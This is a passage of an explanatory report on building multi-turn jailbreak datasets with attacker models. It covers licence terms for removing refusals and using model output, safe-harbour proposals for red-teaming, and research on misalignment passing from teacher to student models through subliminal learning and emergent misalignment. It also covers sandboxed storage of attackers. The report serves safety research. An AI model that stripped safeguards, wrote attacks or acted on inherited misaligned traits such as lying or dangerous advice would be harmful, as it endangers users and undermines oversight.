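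OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. Jailbreaking a target model made by OpenAI could break both rules. The rules are harder to apply if the OpenAI model is the attacker and the target is the developer's own model, because the developer isn't testing OpenAI's model and may not have to bypass its safeguards to get the messages. OpenAI bars using its services for fraud, weapons development and other harms, but it is unclear whether writing a fictional fraudster's messages for defensive training counts as using the service for fraud.

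A ChatGPT subscription doesn't avoid these limits. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid customers from extracting output automatically, which a pipeline making thousands of dialogues would have to do, and from using output to develop competing models.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires customers to get prior authorisation before training any AI model on Claude's outputs, whether or not the model competes with Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, which ConductAtlas dates to June 2025, are narrower. The clause ConductAtlas quotes bans customers only from using the service to train competing models without approval. A developer who read only the Commercial Terms could wrongly conclude that training a non-competing model needs no authorisation.

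The wider ban also affects pipelines in which Claude writes no attacks. *TRACE* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to annotate finished dialogues. Those annotations are outputs too, so a developer who trained a student model on similar annotations would apparently need Anthropic's authorisation.

Customers also need authorisation to jailbreak Claude, and they may not use Claude to circumvent the guardrails of other platforms. So using Claude to attack another company's hosted chatbot looks like a breach, though perhaps not if that company has agreed to the test. It is less clear whether the terms forbid attacking an open-weight model on the developer's own computers, because that doesn't involve another company's service.

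Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibit using the service to develop models that compete with it. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy also bars circumventing safety filters, though it says Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational work.

The providers have a commercial interest in these bans, but OpenAI also gives a safety reason. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on another model's output could gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. The company had also just dealt with a large extraction campaign, in which it detected 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 accounts over two days in July, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026).

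This reason is fairly weak for a dataset of refusals. A student that trains only on the refusals, with the attacker's messages masked, should gain little dangerous skill. The reason is stronger if the student also learns from the target's detailed answers, or if the developer publishes the unsafe answers. But OpenAI's ban doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Open-weight licences

Licences for open-weight models range from a short permission notice to a long contract. Meta's Llama licences are among the more complicated, and they have changed between releases. The Llama 3 licence of April 2024 forbade using the model's output to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Developers may now train another model on the output, but if they distribute that model or make it available, they must begin its name with "Llama".

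Meta also attaches an acceptable-use policy to Llama, which prohibits generating or furthering illegal content. The Llama 3.2 policy (September 2024) added a ban on intentionally removing safety measures, and the Llama 3.3 policy (December 2024) keeps it. The licence lets people modify the model, so a developer who read only the licence could assume that removing refusals was allowed.

Google's Gemma Terms of Use cover Gemma 3 and earlier releases. Google claims no rights in the output, but it treats a model trained on that output as a derivative of Gemma if the training transfers patterns from Gemma so that the new model performs similarly. Anyone who distributes such a derivative has to pass on Google's use restrictions, which include a ban on circumventing safety filters.

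Whether the student counts as a derivative of Gemma could therefore depend on Gemma's role in the pipeline. If Gemma writes only the attacker's messages and the developer masks them from the loss, the student isn't learning to perform like Gemma in any obvious sense. If Gemma is the target and the student learns to copy its answers, the student looks much more like a derivative. The terms don't address loss masking, so this distinction is only an inference from their wording.

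The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences are much simpler and allow people to use, modify and distribute the licensed material for any purpose, including commercially. Anyone who passes on the model has to keep the licence text and notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark modified files. Neither licence restricts the model's output. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and stated that people could use it to train other models.

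Models in the same family can have different licences, so the developer has to check the licence for the exact model and version. Most sizes of Qwen2.5, including the 32B version used for XGuard-Train, are licensed under Apache 2.0, but the 3B and 72B versions have their own terms. Many Mistral models also use Apache 2.0, while some are restricted to research.

| Terms | Run as attacker | Modify | Train another model on output | Publish output |
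|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI services | Unclear for attacks on the developer's own model; no circumventing OpenAI's safeguards | Only through OpenAI's own services | Not for substitutes; some internal classifiers may qualify for an exception | Customer owns it, but may not supply it for prohibited training |
| Anthropic services | Authorisation needed to jailbreak Claude; no circumventing other platforms' guardrails | No access to the parameters | Authorisation needed for any AI model | Customer owns it; unclear if others will train on it |
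| Gemini API | No circumventing safety filters; Google may make exceptions | No access to the parameters | Not for competing models | Unclear if others will train competing models on it |
| Llama 3.3 | Unclear for harmful queries | Yes, but not to remove safety measures | Yes, with "Llama" at the start of a released model's name | No general ban; unclear whether the naming rule binds later users |
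| Gemma 3 | Unclear for harmful queries | Yes, but not to circumvent safety filters | Yes, but some students count as derivatives | Google claims no rights in it |
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Yes | Yes | No restriction | No restriction |

### One dataset made with three attackers

Suppose a company wants 10,000 dialogues to make its commercial assistant safer, and also plans to publish them. The assistant isn't a Llama model. The company runs an Apache-licensed model on its own computers as the target, the judge and the writer of the refusals, so only the attacker model's terms should cause difficulty.

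Removing Llama-3.3-70B's refusals so that it can serve as the attacker appears to break its acceptable-use policy, however good the reason. The policy bans removing "safety measures", and the company could argue that refusals don't count as one, but that argument looks weak. Llama 3.1's policy doesn't contain this ban, so using the older model would avoid the problem. Under either policy, it is unclear whether generating harmful queries for defensive training counts as furthering illegal activity.

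If the company trains its assistant on dialogues with a Llama attacker and offers that assistant to customers, the assistant's name has to begin with "Llama". The licence sets no minimum amount of Llama output, so the rule would apply even if only 10,000 of ten million training examples were these dialogues. Masking the attacker's messages from the loss probably wouldn't help, because they would still be part of the assistant's training input. A company that doesn't want to rename its product would be better off with another attacker.

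Publishing the dialogues is easier, since the licence doesn't generally forbid it. But other developers may then train on them without having accepted Meta's licence, and it is unclear whether the naming rule would bind them. The company could at least record which model wrote the messages, so that other developers can decide for themselves.

If Meta ended the licence because of a breach, the company would have to delete the model and stop using it. The licence doesn't clearly extend that duty to dialogues the company has already generated.

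Replacing Llama with an Apache-licensed Qwen3 model avoids nearly all of these difficulties. The company may remove the model's refusals, use it as an attacker, train the assistant on its output without renaming the assistant, and publish the dialogues. It would have to include the licence and mark its changes only if it also released the modified model. The law still applies to the contents of the dialogues. Downloading a model whose refusals someone else has already removed would bring back the earlier uncertainty about the model's origin.

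A commercial interface causes the most trouble with the last two permissions, training on the output and publishing it. If an OpenAI model agrees to write the messages, the company doesn't need to download it or edit its parameters, neither of which it can do. The main problem is training the assistant, because OpenAI bars using its output to build competing models and the assistant is plausibly a substitute for its services. Publishing the dialogues as training data for other assistants could break the same rule, even though the company owns the output. If the attacker were Claude, the company would need authorisation to train any kind of model on the output.

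Besides having its account closed, the company may face claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement generally protects each side from such claims, but a customer who breaks the restrictions on use loses that protection. It is less clear whether the training ban outlasts the contract. The agreement's list of clauses that survive termination leaves out the ban but includes the clause that incorporates OpenAI's policies.

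### What happened to WizardLM-2?

Microsoft's WizardLM team released WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which was required before release, and promised to put the model back once the test was complete. Microsoft doesn't appear to have done so. As 404 Media reported at the time, people had already downloaded the model and uploaded copies elsewhere.

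The missing test shows only that Microsoft hadn't finished checking WizardLM-2, not that the model was unusually unsafe. It also doesn't make the surviving copies unlawful. Microsoft released the 8x22B version under Apache 2.0, whose copyright permission is irrevocable, so anyone who received the model under that licence can keep using and sharing it as long as they follow the conditions. Microsoft might have argued that the team had no authority to release the model, but it doesn't seem to have tried to stop people from using the copies.

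Ren and colleagues published SafeMTData about six months after WizardLM-2's withdrawal. The model's licence placed no restriction on its output, and taking down the model didn't change that. But the dataset also contains answers from deepseek-chat, a commercial service, so WizardLM-2's licence doesn't determine how the whole dataset may be used. Since January 2025, DeepSeek's terms have expressly allowed customers to train other models on its output. Ren and colleagues generated the answers in 2024, so a careful user would check which terms applied then.

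Anyone who extends SafeMTData now has to trust that their copy of WizardLM-2 matches the original. A developer can avoid this problem with other models by saving the model files together with their checksums (short codes that reveal any change to a file) and licence texts.

### Can a researcher get an exception?

None of the three providers has a general exemption for safety research. Meta's acceptable-use policy doesn't include one, and OpenAI allows research and model evaluation only within its limits on training. A team could therefore be allowed to test a GPT model with multi-turn jailbreaks but still break OpenAI's rules by training a rival assistant on the transcripts.

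OpenAI can grant specific partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, but these cover only the approved partner, use and conditions. For a safety dataset, the team would need an exception that explicitly covers both the attack work and training the student model. If the team wants to publish the dialogues, it should ask about that separately, because the people who download them won't be the approved partner.

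Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program can give approved users adjusted safeguards in those fields. This might reduce refusals for some seed goals, but it doesn't automatically authorise training on the output. It also wouldn't help much with a dataset that covers fraud, harassment and extremism.

This kind of access can change at short notice. OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue in August 2026 to give cybersecurity specialists a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards suited to authorised defensive work. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told members it would end API access for individuals on 20 November. Their API keys would keep working, but the usual refusals would return. A pipeline that depended on this access could then produce far fewer dialogues without any error in its software.

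OpenAI also planned to train on individual users' Daybreak Blue sessions from 29 November, even if those users had opted out of training. After complaints, it promised a separate way to opt out. Business accounts were exempt from both changes. The type of account therefore matters, as well as the model, for a team building an unpublished set of jailbreaks.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed more general protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They argued that providers' bans and account suspensions discourage independent testing, and asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing problems. A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts, for example by letting universities or other trusted organisations approve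 researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

Separating the two commitments makes sense, because a company that promises not to sue could still close a researcher's account. Companies might worry that real attackers would claim to be researchers. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring disclosure and allowing independent review of who qualifies, but somebody would have to pay for that review and make decisions quickly enough for the access to be useful.

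Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that protect researchers, and a way to send each report to every developer it affects. Sharing reports of jailbreaks would be useful because an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's.

A change in the law might not be enough to protect this research. In 2024, researchers asked the US government for an exemption from a copyright rule against bypassing technical access controls, so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harms. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on such exemptions, declined in October. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, including account suspensions, rather than from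 the copyright rule. An exemption would therefore have left the companies free to enforce their terms.

Even a strong safe harbour would cover only part of a safety-data project. It best suits a developer who tests a commercial model and reports the weaknesses to its provider, and it poorly suits one who uses the commercial model as an attacker to test something else. The developer would still need a separate agreement to train a commercial student model on the resulting dialogues, even with permission to look for flaws in the provider's model.

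## Is it inconsistent to build safety data with unsafe models, and can their faults spread?

The pipeline seems inconsistent because it teaches the student not to help people who want to cause harm, using dialogues that exist only because another model did help. If every model already behaved as the student should, nobody could make the training data this way.

Using an unsafe attacker is inconsistent only for a developer who thinks that no model should write an attack. A more common view is that models serving the public shouldn't help people cause harm. Using a helpful-only model on a laboratory's own computers is consistent with that view, and the model is working as its developer intended when it complies. The charge of inconsistency is fairer when a developer relies on a publicly released model that arguably should have refused.

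### Is the unsafe attacker justified?

The best argument for this practice is that a developer can't find out how a model fails under attack without attacking it, and that the model being trained only has to learn the safe reply. *GPT-Red* adds that existing collections of attacks are too small to prepare a model for attackers who adapt. OpenAI has used increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) used an attack technique to generate negative examples that improved other models' robustness.

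This defence justifies using an attacker model, but not necessarily the most dangerous one available. If a released model with its safeguards in place can write the required queries, removing another model's safeguards adds risk for little benefit.

One objection is that using models without safeguards makes removing safeguards look normal. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues considered removing refusals to get more attacker models but didn't, partly for lack of time and partly because they thought such work belonged in restricted settings. Thousands of uncensored models are already public, so one more private copy probably changes little, though publishing the altered model does more to spread the practice.

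The objection that training creates a reusable weapon is stronger. Paulus and colleagues present their attacker's generality as a benefit, but that generality would also make a leak dangerous. GPT-Red even successfully attacked a real AI-powered vending machine.

A team that uses Qwen3 because it complies with harmful requests also benefits from another developer's weak safety training, which the team might criticise in a safety report. Using Qwen3 this way doesn't make it less safe, and the resulting data may make other models safer. But the team now has a reason to hope that Qwen's developer never improves that training, which is awkward for a safety project.

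### What if safeguards improve everywhere?

If every new model refused to write harmful queries, outside safety researchers would run out of models that would write them, while malicious users would keep using old models or models with their safeguards removed. Better safeguards would then hinder safety research without stopping malicious users.

This argument is only partly right, because defenders can keep the old models too. They can also remove the refusals from new open-weight models if the licence allows it. Malicious users have an advantage mainly where the licence forbids this, since they can ignore the licence. If removing refusals became technically difficult, or developers stopped releasing model parameters, both groups would lose access to new attacker models.

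Old attackers would also become less effective for everyone as targets improved. In the earlier example from Panfilov and colleagues' trend line, an attacker well behind its target had a predicted success rate of 9%. This would hinder defenders more, because they need many successes. At that rate, they would need about 111,000 seed goals to collect 10,000 successful dialogues, whereas a malicious user may need only one success and can write some of the messages personally.

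Better protection of public models would hurt universities, small companies and independent testers most, and large laboratories least, because the laboratories can make helpful-only models. That is a good reason to give outside researchers a dependable source of attacker models, but not to leave public models badly protected.

### Would controlled access solve this?

Rahman, Rohde and colleagues call for controlled facilities where researchers can test frontier systems under access restrictions. So few models will play the attacker that reproducible research currently depends on "the incidental availability of a compliant model", and results from that model may not apply to a more capable attacker. They want access restricted because distributing offensive tools widely would help malicious users as well as researchers.

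Their release shows how hard this is. They published their code, evaluation software and a library of attack tactics on a public code-hosting site, for research and defensive use. They removed the operational harmful content from the published conversations, but stating an intended use doesn't stop people from using the rest for other purposes. Publishing the code does let other researchers check the results, which would be harder in a closed facility.

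Controlled access also lets whoever grants it decide who counts as a researcher. OpenAI's criteria for joining its network of outside testers have included relevant expertise, a passion for improving AI safety and no conflicts of interest. These are reasonable, but a company that chooses its own critics also has a conflict of interest. ITPro reported that OpenAI planned a trusted-partner system that would give only known groups access to its latest models for security work. A capable student without a well-known institution might never get access under such a system.

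There is some precedent for controlled access working. According to OpenAI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent and later tested the released product. But a government body is probably the easiest applicant to approve, and CAISI's access was for finding flaws in a product rather than generating training data.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing the testers and choosing their level of access as separate decisions. A facility for attacker models could do the same. It could run the attacker itself, accept seed goals from researchers and return finished dialogues, so most users would never handle the model's parameters. Keeping each version available for several years would let other teams repeat the work. An independent body could approve users,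 as in the safe-harbour proposal.

That arrangement makes sense for a strong purpose-trained attacker, but if the attacker is no better than a Qwen3 model that anyone can download, it would slow researchers down and do almost nothing to stop malicious users.

### Can a trait pass through harmless-looking data?

Even when using an unsafe attacker is justified, its faults might pass to the student. The most surprising route could be subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A student made from the same base model trains on what remains, without seeing the instruction, and often comes to prefer owls.

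Cloud and colleagues found that students could also inherit misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning. Misalignment here means harmful or deceptive behaviour that the developer didn't intend.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared base model matters. Suppose both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and a small change $\delta$ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to changes in the parameters. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

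$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^\top J\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or sideways, never in the opposite direction, even if the input is a list of numbers. The calculation does not guarantee this for a student that started from different parameters.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer through numbers doesn't require a shared base model, although it was usually much weaker without one. Cloud and colleagues had concluded that a shared base model was necessary. Tang and colleagues trained small students on numbers from teachers biased towards a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models.

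| Teacher and student | Students whose preference exceeded every control's | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

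A particular run can show a large effect even when the median is low. With different starting parameters and data order, the largest increase was still 61.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the effect is usually weak because much of the signal depends on internal features specific to one model.

The training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this because full fine-tuning also transferred the trait when they used far more data. But LoRA made a large difference when students were trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one with the smallest LoRA setting did so 87% of the time.

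These results suggest that LoRA's limited update makes a student more likely to pick up unwanted traits, rather than protecting it from them. This matters for jailbreak data because the SafeMTData and XGuard-Train students were both trained with LoRA.

Ordinary text can also pass traits from one model to another. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B (the teachers), had them answer harmless prompts and filtered out any misaligned answers. They then trained a normal copy of Llama-3.1-8B (the student) on the remaining answers. The student's rate of misaligned answers averaged 57.6%, compared with 83.3% for the teachers and 6.7% for the original model. When the teachers answered only mathematics problems, the student's rate was 25.6%. Using only mathematics problems therefore reduced how much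 misalignment passed to the student, but filtering individual answers didn't prevent it from passing.

### Can narrow harmful training change a model more broadly?

Emergent misalignment requires no hidden signal because the training data is openly bad. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

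Researchers disagree about the cause. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that such training strengthens internal features linked to jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect differs from a change of persona and depends heavily on the format of the data. Attacker messages are full of manipulation, so learning to write them could be dangerous if personas explain the effect. But they appear on the user's side of the conversation, and if format matters more, results from training on harmful answers may not apply to them.

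Adding good data may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But with 20% insecure code, the rate rose to 22.3% when the model had instructions to format its answers like code. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code.

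Askin and colleagues are more optimistic about repair. They found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on aligned answers, even for a different topic or task, usually brought misalignment close to zero. But their tests may not have included the cues that would bring it back. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers used health data to repair a model trained on bad code. An internal "toxic persona" feature weakened but didn't return to its original level. Developers should therefore treat good data as a partial remedy.

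### What does this mean for jailbreak dialogues?

None of the subliminal learning or emergent misalignment studies discussed here trains a student model on multi-turn jailbreak dialogues and checks whether it inherits the attacker's traits, so the risk has to be inferred from other tasks. The risk also depends on how the developer uses each part of the dialogue.

**Masking the user messages** is probably the safest design with respect to the attacker, because the student isn't trained to imitate those messages and the calculation above doesn't apply to them. *TAME* (2026), which tries to find the words responsible for emergent misalignment, examines the model's responses for the same reason. This is a sensible assumption about where to look, but it doesn't show that masked messages are harmless.

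The models that write the answers matter more as teachers than the attacker does. If the student trains only on replacement refusals, its main teacher is the model that wrote them. If it also trains on the target's harmless answers, the target is a teacher too. If a copy of the student with its safeguards removed writes those answers, the teacher shares the student's base model and might also have a fault. A developer who checks the attacker carefully but lets an unsafe model write the refusals is probably overlooking the greater risk.

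Indirect evidence suggests that reading harmful text is less dangerous than learning to continue it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful advice in models' prompts in different forms. When the advice appeared in documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro's misalignment rate on unrelated questions stayed below 1%. When it appeared as examples of the assistant's own answers, the rate was about 30 percentage points higher. Labelling the advice as negative examples also prevented the effect. But the study involved no training, and several other models showed no difference between the forms.

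**If the student is trained on the user messages**, it learns to write attacks as well as refuse them, so the attacker teaches it directly. The worst choice would be an attacker and a student with the same base model, such as a Llama-3.1-8B stripped of its safeguards writing data for an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Even without subliminal transfer, the developer would have deliberately taught the student an offensive skill.

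It is unknown whether this would also make the student a worse assistant. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily between prompts with the same task than between prompts on the same topic. Writing a user's message is a different task from answering one, which might limit the damage. But they tested only advice, tutoring, critique and summarising, which all involved writing the assistant's response.

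The closest comparison is self-play, in which the same parameters learn both attack and defence, as in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026). Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since a model might learn to attack only in a clearly marked role. But in some self-play runs the attacker began to refuse, which shows that behaviour can carry over from one role to the other, and it would be worse if the attacker's behaviour carried over to the defender. Paulus and colleagues got the benefits of an adapting attacker with separate models, so a developer has little reason to accept this risk.

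**Harmful replies kept as negative examples.** Preference training should push the student away from these replies, so ordinary emergent misalignment seems less likely than if the student learned to copy them. The difficulty is that a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rewards only a relative improvement. For a safe reply $y^+$ and a harmful reply $y^-$, its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

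where $\pi$ is the student's probability of a reply to the prompt, $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $\sigma$ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the student to its original behaviour. Suppose the safe reply becomes half as likely and the harmful one a tenth as likely. The loss improves, even though the student is now less likely to give the safe reply, and the lost probability has to go to other replies.

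*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that using preference training to teach a model to refuse unsafe prompts can shift probability from the preferred refusals to harmful responses. Discarding the training pairs that a similarity score identified as risky prevented this. A developer using negative examples should therefore measure how often the student refuses, as well as whether it prefers the safe reply in each pair.

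Preference pairs can also carry hidden traits. Feng and colleagues describe a method that transfers a bias just by selecting which pairs from an existing dataset the student trains on. This suggests that the model choosing the pairs deserves some scrutiny, although an ordinary judge that only checks for harm selects much more crudely. If an unsafe model writes only the rejected replies, it is unclear whether the student will ignore that model's hidden traits, move away from them or pick some of them up.

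Mistakes in handling the data may be a more immediate danger. If a judge misses a harmful answer, or a later project uses the rejected replies as ordinary training examples, the student learns the harmful text directly. Given the 5% result for insecure code, we can't assume that a few such errors will have no effect among thousands of refusals, though nobody has established the equivalent threshold for jailbreak dialogues.

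A developer can check for these effects by training otherwise identical students with and without the suspect data. Feng and colleagues recommend looking for a trait in answers to everyday questions as well as asking about it directly, because direct questions can miss it. For jailbreak data, some everyday questions should follow a conversation that resembles the training dialogues, in case the fault appears only in that setting.

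### How should a developer store and use the attacker?

How tightly an attacker model is secured should depend on how much it adds to what malicious users already have. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that OpenAI considers GPT-Red too dangerous to share. Securing an unmodified Qwen3 as tightly would achieve little because anyone can already download it, but its attack prompts, successful transcripts and any further-trained version may still need protection.

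Most people on a project need the attacker's dialogues but not direct access to the model. A developer can let these people submit seed goals through an internal service and allow only a few named people to copy or change the model's parameters. Small LoRA files need the same protection as full models, because someone could recreate the attacker by combining a stolen file with a public base model.

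Rahman, Rohde and colleagues recommend running experiments in sandboxed environments, which are cut off from other systems. An attacker that only writes dialogue doesn't need web access, email or the ability to run programs. Its computer should connect only to the approved target and judge, and the target shouldn't have access to real accounts or tools. If the target is a commercial service, the connection should go through a gateway that blocks every other destination.

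The developer should log who ran the attacker, which model version they used, which goals they submitted and where the output went. These records help the developer detect misuse and trace a fault found later in a student model. Because full transcripts contain the harmful material, most staff should see only identifiers, categories and verdicts. A smaller group can hold the encrypted transcripts and the keys.

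Once the student has passed its tests, the developer can delete failed drafts, duplicate transcripts, temporary copies of the attacker and harmful replies no longer needed for training. Backups and copies on rented computers must be deleted too. Deleting everything would make it impossible to investigate a hidden fault, so it makes sense to keep the final training set, the settings and one restricted copy of any attacker that others can't download again. Each should have an owner and a date for deciding whether to keep it. Without these dates, a team that trains a stronger attacker for every new student will accumulate attackers that nobody is using.
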